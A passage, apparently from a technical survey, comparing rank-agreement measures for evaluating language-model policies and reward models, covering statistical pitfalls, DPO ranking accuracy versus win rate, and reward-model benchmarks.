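The last two take their weights from the policy ranking. The perfect policy loses most on the measure that emphasises the top. A researcher comparing the three scores might wrongly conclude that the policy makes its mistakes among the best responses, since that is usually the reason an AP correlation is below tau.

Adding raters makes the majority label more accurate, but slowly. If each rater is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time and a majority of 25 is right 85% of the time. If people truly differ about which response is better, adding raters will not resolve the disagreement.

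In practice, the error chances have to be estimated. Urbano and Marrero do this by resampling the search queries or by fitting a distribution to the differences between two systems' scores. The same could be done with several raters' scores for each response. In 30,000 simulated evaluations, Urbano and Marrero's estimates were off by about 0.065 with 10 queries and 0.035 with 50. They were too high on average, especially with few queries, so an estimate based on a handful of raters is probably optimistic.

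### Counting large gaps more

One response to noisy labels is to give close pairs less weight. Gao and Oard (2015), in *A Head-Weighted Gap-Sensitive Correlation Coefficient*, adapt AP correlation by replacing counts with score differences. At each rank, AP correlation uses the share of the responses above that belong there. Their version uses

(sum of the quality gaps for the correctly ordered pairs) / (sum of the quality gaps for all pairs at that rank)

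and then averages over ranks as before.

They tested it on 61 search systems from TREC 5 by swapping the systems within five randomly chosen pairs. When the swapped systems differed significantly, the new measure averaged 0.65 and AP correlation averaged 0.68. When they didn't, the new measure averaged 0.97 and AP correlation 0.92. The new measure therefore separates serious errors from trivial ones more clearly, although AP correlation already does this quite well.

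The gap-sensitive measure works as intended in the middle of our list. If C has a quality of 5 and D has 4.9, and the policy swaps them, AP correlation falls to 0.83 but the gap-sensitive measure falls only to 0.99.

However, it fails for the top two responses, the pair with the most weight and perhaps the noisiest label. The response at rank 2 has only one response above it, so the numerator contains either the same gap as the denominator or no gap. The share is therefore 1 or 0, however small the gap is. If A scores 10 and B scores 9.99, swapping them still lowers the measure to 0.50, the same value AP correlation gives.

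Dividing once at the end, instead of at each rank, solves this. If we multiply each pair's AP weight by its quality gap and divide by the total, swapping A and B gives a score of 0.78 when their qualities are 10 and 8, and 0.99 when they are 10 and 9.9.

Vezzuto divides once in this way, for tau and both top-weighted measures, but expresses each gap as a share of the higher score. The gap between 10 and 8 then counts as 0.2, and the gap between 2 and 0 counts as 1. This fivefold difference more than cancels the top weighting of AP correlation, so swapping the two best responses gives 0.83 and swapping the two worst gives 0.79.

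All gap-sensitive measures need scores on a meaningful scale. Gao and Oard acknowledge that their measure assumes a difference of 0.2 matters twice as much as a difference of 0.1. Large gaps can also be unreliable. A judge model may consistently score one response two points higher because it is longer, and weighting by the gap would give that bias more influence.

### Counting only clear differences

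Kutlu and colleagues use statistical significance in place of the size of the gap. Each pair contributes 1 minus a penalty, and the measure is the average over all pairs. The penalty depends on the order of the pair and on whether the difference is significant in each ranking:

| Difference is significant in | Same order | Opposite order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both rankings | 0 | 2 |
| One ranking | α | α + β |
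| Neither ranking | 0 | β |

With α = 0 and β = 2, this is ordinary tau. Most of the experiments use α = 1 and β = 0.5, so swapping two systems that are indistinguishable in both rankings receives a quarter of the full penalty. A top-weighted version applies the same penalties within AP correlation.

In one experiment, swapping neighbouring systems in the TREC 8 ranking until tau fell to 0.9 lowered AP correlation to 0.79. With α and β both set to zero, so that only clear reversals count, the two new measures were 0.996 and 0.989. Nearly all the apparent disagreement was between systems that the evaluation couldn't distinguish in at least one of the rankings.

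The new measures also changed some practical conclusions. For one collection, Kutlu and colleagues compared a full ranking of 30 systems with two cheaper rankings, one based on expert judgments and the other on crowdworker judgments of the same sample of documents. Tau was 0.905 for the experts and 0.937 for the crowdworkers, which would suggest that the crowdworkers judged better. The significance-aware measure reversed the order, with 0.873 for the experts and 0.854 for the crowdworkers. Kutlu and colleagues count this in the measure's favour because they expected the experts to do better. But 30 systems form only 435 pairs, so the gap in tau is about seven pairs, and either result could be due to chance.

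When this is adapted to policies, significance applies only to the quality ranking, because a policy's log-probabilities are exact numbers, not averages over a sample. The natural version is an older one that Kutlu and colleagues attribute to Cormack and Lynam, which calculates tau using only the pairs that differ significantly in the true ranking. In one of Kutlu and colleagues' tests of cheaper evaluation methods, this tau was above 0.995 for every method, too high to separate them. That is less of a worry for policies, which often misorder responses that clearly differ in quality.

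The small number of raters is a bigger obstacle. If five people independently choose at random between two responses, they all make the same choice 6% of the time, so even a unanimous verdict from five raters isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Reaching that level takes at least six raters, and most preference datasets have only one per comparison.

Dropping unclear pairs also changes what the test measures. If the two best responses are hard to tell apart, their pair is among the first dropped, and the remaining pairs mostly compare good responses with bad ones. The score becomes more reliable but no longer shows how well the policy orders its best responses. For measuring that, the labelling budget is better spent on extra raters for the top pairs.

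### Averaging over prompts

The pairs from one prompt aren't independent, because they share responses. If a policy badly overrates one response, it gets several pairs wrong at once. For a random ranking of five responses, which form ten pairs, tau has a variance of 0.167, compared with 0.1 if the pairs were independent. For 50 responses, treating the 1,225 pairs as independent would understate the standard error by a factor of more than three.

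The prompt is the right unit of analysis, so a researcher should calculate one score per prompt, average the scores, and estimate the uncertainty with a *bootstrap*. This draws the same number of prompts at random with replacement, recalculates the average, and repeats both steps perhaps 10,000 times. The range containing the middle 95% of these averages is a 95% confidence interval. Prompts that are paraphrases of each other should be drawn as a group.

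Bootstrapping the difference between two policies' scores on each prompt is a better way to compare them than checking whether their separate intervals overlap. Hard prompts tend to lower both scores, and taking the difference removes this shared variation. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, 500 prompts give a margin of about ±0.035, and detecting a true difference of 0.03 would usually take well over 700 prompts.

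Pooling all pairs into one total also gives prompts with more candidates more weight. A list of ten candidates has 45 pairs and a list of five has 10, so the longer list would count four and a half times as much. Using the same number of candidates for every prompt avoids this and keeps the chance level constant for overlap measures. If the lengths must vary, the researcher can subtract each length's chance level before averaging.

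The bootstrap captures only the variation from sampling prompts. If a single judge model labelled everything and scores long answers too highly, adding prompts will narrow the interval around the same biased score. Repeating the analysis with a second judge or a separate group of raters is a better check for this bias.

Researchers need to choose a measure as carefully as they handle the statistics. When Kutlu and colleagues compared four ways of ranking the TREC 10 systems without human judgments, random sampling came first on tau and AP correlation but last on the gap-sensitive measure and the top-weighted, significance-aware one. Researchers who try several measures and report the most flattering can therefore often find support for the method they prefer. With five independent measures and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. The chance is lower when the measures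 are correlated, but still above 5%.

Researchers should choose the measure, its weights, the ranking that determines those weights, the rule for ties and how to handle length before they see any scores. These choices should depend on how people will use the policy, for instance whether they get a single draw or the best of 16. Reporting plain tau alongside the chosen measure takes almost no extra work and lets readers see how much the weighting changed the result.

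## Whether rank agreement predicts the quality of what models write

A precise rank measure can still be a poor guide to how well a policy writes. To check this, researchers need several policies, a rank agreement score for each, and a separate judgment of the text they generate. Chen and colleagues made this comparison in 2024, and Haldar and colleagues have since made it with longer lists. There is more evidence about reward models, because a researcher can compare a single benchmark's scores for dozens of these models with their results.

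### Ranking accuracy and win rate during training

Chen and colleagues tested four open chat models from 2023 and early 2024 on AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset. Ranking accuracy was 40% to 42% by raw probability and 53% to 54% after length normalisation, where chance is 50%. According to the formula for a perfectly trained policy, the same models should have reached 93% to 99% by raw probability and 73% to 98% after normalisation (medians over a range of β values). These were state-of-the-art chat models at the time, so a policy could evidently write well by the standards of its day even if it ranked fixed responses at about chance level.

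The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on Anthropic's preference data. When validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially misordered. The loss had fallen mostly because the model widened the gap on pairs it already ordered correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

They also measured the win rate of successive checkpoints on 500 training prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain this, because the loss on held-out data was still falling.

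A second experiment varied how strongly the reference model influences the DPO loss, using nine settings from zero to twice the usual strength. The two measures moved together when the reference model had a strong influence and the policy stayed close to it. Chen and colleagues suspect that optimising the gap between preferred and rejected responses too much damages writing abilities the model acquired in pre-training.

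Likelihood displacement, described earlier, would produce the same pattern, because ranking accuracy can rise while probability moves to text that nobody has rated.

This evidence comes from one small model on one dataset, so we can't infer from it where the turning point lies for other policies. But it suggests that ranking accuracy is safer for comparing policies that have all stayed close to the same starting model.

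### Five responses instead of two

Haldar and colleagues trained seven base models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on ranked lists of five responses. Of the 3,854 prompts with complete lists, 2,279 remained after the filter described earlier removed those with close reward-model scores, including 369 for testing. The required gap of 0.5 is fairly small compared with the typical difference of about 18 between the best and worst responses to a prompt.

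Each model was trained five times with different random seeds. On Qwen 0.5B, the best method raised Spearman's correlation from 0.03 to 0.16. Top-1 accuracy rose from 23.9% to 28.9%, where chance is 20%, so the policy ranked the best response first on about 19 more of the 369 prompts. Results varied very little between seeds, but all five runs used the same test prompts, so this variation doesn't show how much the results depend on which prompts were chosen.

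To measure the quality of generated text, they had each trained model answer 805 instructions with greedy decoding. GPT-4.1 mini compared the answers with those of the same model before preference training. Qwen 1.5B is the only model for which they give exact figures for both rank agreement and win rate:

| Training method | Spearman's correlation | Top-1 accuracy | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
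| Total variation | 0.129 | 26.7% | 81.2% |
| Reverse KL | 0.154 | 27.3% | 70.1% |
| Mallows-RCPO | 0.039 | 24.1% | 58.8% |
| PL-DPO | 0.047 | 24.7% | 56.5% |

The top two are the researchers' own methods, named after the statistical distances they use. The other two are earlier methods for ranked lists. PL-DPO extends DPO with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of five, then the best of the remaining four, and so on.

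Both new methods beat both older ones on all three measures, so rank agreement separates the better pair of methods from the worse pair. Within each pair, however, the method with the higher correlation had the lower win rate. The difference in correlation between PL-DPO and Mallows-RCPO is small enough to be noise, but the difference between reverse KL and total variation is about three times its standard error. Choosing the method with the highest correlation would have meant picking reverse KL, whose win rate was 11 percentage points lower than total variation's.

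Top-1 accuracy puts the four methods in the same order as Spearman's correlation, so looking only at the top of the list would not have helped. Haldar and colleagues don't report a top-weighted coefficient such as AP correlation, so we can't tell whether one would have predicted writing quality better. Even if they had, four methods would be too few to show this, because a measure that ranked them at random would get the order exactly right one time in 24.

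The losses themselves may explain the reversal. Let r be β times the log of a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. For a pair in which response i outranks response j, the losses are

- reverse KL: exp(−rᵢ) + rⱼ
- total variation: (σ(rⱼ) − σ(rᵢ))/2

Under reverse KL, lowering rⱼ by 1 always reduces the loss by 1, however improbable response j has become. The total variation loss levels off once the two responses are far apart, so lowering rⱼ further barely reduces it. Reverse KL may therefore keep improving the order of the list while moving probability to text outside it. This is only a guess, and the win rates are mixed. Total variation won on three of the four models with reported win rates, but reverse KL did better on Gemma 2B, 69.1% to 65.8%.

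The sample outputs also show a failure that rank agreement on a fixed list can't detect. When asked which breed of dog is smallest, the PL-DPO version of Qwen 1.5B repeated the question and then printed the same foreign-language token until it ran out of space. The versions trained with the two new methods both answered "Chihuahua". A policy can rank candidates from instruction-following models well and still give most of its own probability to text that breaks down like this.

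### A good correlation without a good first choice

The larger Qwen 7B scored much better, with a Spearman correlation of 0.49 after training with total variation. But much of this correlation may come from recognising the worst response, which the same weak model usually wrote. The table compares the trained policy with the earlier hypothetical policy that puts the worst response last and orders the other four at random.

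| Measure | Worst last, others random | Qwen 7B before preference training | Qwen 7B after total variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs in the right order | 70% | 67.9% | 70.0% |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 25% | 29.3% | 28.4% |
| Whole order correct | 4.2% | 3.0% | 4.8% |

The hypothetical policy has no information about which of the four better responses to prefer, yet it scores close to the trained model on every measure. This doesn't prove that Qwen 7B can only identify the worst response, because other patterns of error could give the same averages. Recalculating the correlation without the worst response on each prompt would show how much agreement remains.

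The table also shows that most of the agreement existed before preference training, which added only 0.05 to the correlation. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that the training worked. The improvement over the base model is more informative.

For Qwen 7B, the order of the methods also depends on whether we measure agreement over the whole list or only at the top. Total variation had the highest Spearman's correlation of the four methods but the lowest top-1 accuracy, slightly below that of the untrained model. PL-DPO had the lowest correlation, 0.45, and the highest top-1 accuracy, 30.5%. The gap in top-1 accuracy is only about eight prompts. Haldar and colleagues report no win rates for Qwen 7B, so we can't tell from their data which measure favored the method that produced better responses.

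### Which pairs the training losses emphasise

If the order of the best responses matters most, training could emphasise them too, but the losses that Haldar and colleagues compare do not. Their two methods give each pair of responses a weight that grows with the distance between their ranks. In a list of five, the pair made up of the best and worst responses gets the most weight, 16% of the total. The two worst responses get 10%, the same as under equal weighting, but the two best get only 4%.

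PL-DPO also puts more weight on the low end of the ranking at first. If each response's r could change independently, the loss would initially widen the gap between the two worst responses four times as fast as the gap between the two best, because the last choice in the Plackett-Luce model compares only the two worst responses, while the two best are always compared within a larger set. Ordinary DPO on all ten pairs would initially widen both gaps equally fast.

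| Training method | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
| PL-DPO | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| Total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |
| Reverse KL | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.483 |

These are Spearman correlations, the only measure the researchers report for ordinary DPO. PL-DPO, which trains on whole lists, improves only slightly on ordinary DPO, and on Qwen 1.5B the difference is within the margin of error. The two new methods improve much more, but they change both the weights and the form of the loss, so we can't attribute the gain to either change alone.

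Spearman's correlation penalises large displacements most, so it also suits a loss that emphasises distant pairs. A loss that does well on this measure may not produce the model that writes best. The theory behind the new methods would allow a loss whose weights compare only the best response with the other four, but Haldar and colleagues tested only one set of weights. Training the same model with those weights and with the ones they tested, then comparing win rates, would directly test top weighting.

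### How well benchmarks for reward models predict results

A reward model is useful only if it improves the text another model produces. Researchers therefore check whether its benchmark score predicts its results in best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses lists of four responses, usually one correct and three incorrect. A reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct response highest, so for most of the benchmark the score is top-1 accuracy, with a chance level of 25%. Malik and colleagues also used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses from an 8-billion-parameter model on seven tasks, including mathematics and coding. The correlation between benchmark score and average result was an impressive 0.87, but the reward models ranged widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

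Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well than those of best-of-n sampling. The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with very low scores tended to give poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good ones. Some of the highest scorers barely improved the policy because they had been built from a different base model than the policy. Other benchmarks also predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results.

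This contrast makes sense because best-of-n only selects from responses the policy already writes. PPO changes the policy, which can then move towards responses the reward model overrates. Ma and colleagues observed this in their study of personalised responses, where PPO had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With best-of-16, all six reward models improved on the untrained policy's average score of 0.136. With PPO, scores ranged from 0.077 to 0.333, and two reward models made the policy worse.

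The benchmark correctly identified the best of the six reward models for both uses. But the reward model that came last on the benchmark, with an accuracy not far above chance, came second in practice both times. For PPO, the agreement between the benchmark and the results was 0.48 by a weighted tau and 0.37 by Spearman's correlation. The weighted figure is higher largely because the benchmark got first place right. With only six models, a random order would produce a Spearman's correlation at least as high about a quarter of the time.

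### Which comparisons matter most

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) directly tested which part of the quality ranking is most informative. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the preference labels reversed. They then treated each model in turn as the true standard and measured how much quality a policy lost when optimised for one of the other nine instead.

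Ordinary accuracy predicted this loss with a Spearman correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different losses. The researchers then sorted many responses to each prompt by true quality and calculated accuracy separately for pairs from different parts of the list. Accuracy on pairs of a high-ranked and a middle-ranked response best predicted the loss for PPO, while accuracy on pairs of a middle-ranked and a low-ranked response best predicted it for best-of-n.

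Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so it writes mostly high-quality responses, and how the reward model scores those matters more. The best-of-n result is more surprising, since the user sees only the top-scored response. One possible reason is that quality drops only slightly when the second-best response is chosen instead of the best, but drops a lot when a poor one is chosen. Whatever the reason, no single set of weights suits both PPO and best-of-n.

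These reward models differed only in how many random labelling errors their training data contained. Reward models used in practice also have systematic biases, such as a preference for long answers, which optimisation can exploit more easily than random errors.

### Errors among the best responses

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger theoretical case for giving more weight to the top of the ranking. Its "tail" is the high-quality end, the opposite of how we have used the word. The paper analyzes what happens when training is perfect but the reward model orders some responses wrongly.

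Let each response's true quality be its percentile among the reference model's responses, from 0 to 1. Suppose that the reward model's scores cover the same range, and let f turn the true quality into the reward model's score. The trained policy's expected quality is then

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) × e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

Training weights a response with score u by e^(u/β), which grows exponentially with the score. How far the policy moves from the reference model depends only on β, not on f, so the comparison between reward models is fair. The table applies the formula to a reward model that completely reverses the order within one half of the list. An untrained policy would score 0.50.

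| Reward model's order | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All correct | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Worse half reversed | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Better half reversed | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With light training (β = 1), a reward model that reverses the better half of the responses lowers expected quality by almost the same amount as one that reverses the worse half. With heavy training (β = 0.1), the first lowers it by 0.30 and the second by only 0.002. Tau would give the two reward models the same score. The weight given to the top ranks should therefore depend on how strongly training pushes the policy towards high scores.

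The errors here stay within one half of the list. A reward model that ranked a terrible response first would do far more damage.

Zhang and colleagues also experimented with *rubrics*, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for grading a response. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then refined it by looking for differences between pairs of responses. Some pairs came from a good model and others from a stronger one, which the researchers call "great". They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each type of rubric, and GPT-4.1 judged its responses against those of the already trained Qwen3-8B.

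| Pairs used to refine the rubric | Accuracy on stronger responses | Accuracy on weaker responses | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, medical prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| Four great, more diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% |

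Accuracy here is how often the rubric agrees with GPT-4.1 about which of two responses is better. It can fall below 50% because ties count as errors.

The table supports top weighting less firmly than the theory does. In the clearest comparison, replacing one good pair with one great pair made the rubric better at judging strong responses and slightly worse at judging weak ones, and win rates rose. This supports the view that accuracy at the top matters more. But in the last step, more diverse pairs lowered accuracy on strong responses and raised it on weak ones, and win rates rose again. Both changes in accuracy are also small for a test on 1,000 prompts.

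Still, the rubrics were much less accurate on pairs of strong responses than on pairs of weak ones. An average over both would hide this, so a reward model that looks adequate overall may be close to useless for telling very good responses apart.

### Why some errors do no harm

Zhang and colleagues' formula assumes that training reaches its optimum. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies how a policy approaches that optimum under *policy gradient* methods, the family that includes PPO. The analysis uses a simplified setting with a single prompt.

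In the simplest version, each response y has a score that determines its probability, and training changes this score at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where V is the policy's current average reward. Responses with above-average rewards gain, but improbable ones gain slowly. Errors on improbable responses therefore have little effect. Neither do most errors on responses that the reward model already scores below average, unless it has underrated one of the best. Both results favour giving less weight to mistakes among poor responses.

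Some reward errors can help, such as giving a mediocre response too low a reward, because they can keep the policy from stalling near it. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre response has a reward of 0.6 and a probability of 50%, and everything else has a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.31. Training on the true reward initially raises the policy's score for each of these two responses at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That rate is 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.0069 for the best response and 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.145 for the mediocre one, which is 21 times as fast. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stall near such mediocre responses for an arbitrarily long time.

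Now suppose a faulty reward model gives the mediocre response a reward of 0. The average reward falls to 0.01, the best response's score rises at a rate of 0.0099, and the mediocre one's score falls. This reward model has a lower ranking accuracy, because it gives mediocre and bad responses the same reward, but it trains the policy faster.

Shang and colleagues use this theory to weight each ranking error by how much it would harm a particular policy. Across several datasets and three model families, these weighted accuracies usually predicted results after reinforcement learning better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes weak. The weights depend on the policy's probabilities, unlike the fixed rank weights of AP correlation or hyperbolic weighted tau.

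A policy that stalls in this way ranks a mediocre response above the best one, though it may order the rest correctly. Top-weighted measures emphasise this kind of mistake.

### From reward models to policies

This evidence applies only partly to a policy's own ranking, because PPO can make a bad response far more common when a reward model overrates it. When the policy itself ranks a bad response too high, no further process optimizes for that response, so the harm depends on how often the policy writes it.

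A reward model can give equally good wordings the same high score, but a policy has to divide its probability between them. A policy can therefore harmlessly rank one of these wordings below a worse response, which would be an error in a reward model.

DPO uses the policy's change from the reference model as an implicit reward. Reward accuracy tests this reward, so the findings about reward models apply more directly to reward accuracy than to ranking accuracy.

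Two of Wen and colleagues' findings probably still carry over. Tests with more responses per prompt predicted results better, even with the same total number of responses or the same labelling budget, which favours lists of five or more over pairs. The most useful comparisons also depend on how hard the system optimises, much as how much each mistake in a policy's ranking matters depends on the temperature.

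### Testing responses that the policy writes

Among the responses a policy writes, its users most need the more probable ones to be better. The experiments on policies described above don't test whether they are, because Chen and colleagues used existing preference pairs and Haldar and colleagues used responses from other models.

A researcher could test this directly by drawing perhaps 50 responses per prompt from each policy and having a judge score them. They could then calculate tau and a top-weighted measure on each policy's own samples, calculate both again on a shared fixed list, and see which of the four scores best predicts win rate. The win rates should come from fresh samples and a different judge, so that one judge's biases don't affect both the agreement scores and the win rates.

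Such a test would need many more than four policies, trained to varying distances from the reference model. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a measure could look excellent on lightly trained policies and fail on heavily trained ones. The test should also include at least one policy that often breaks down into repetition, because this would show up in the policy's own samples but not in a fixed list of fluent responses.
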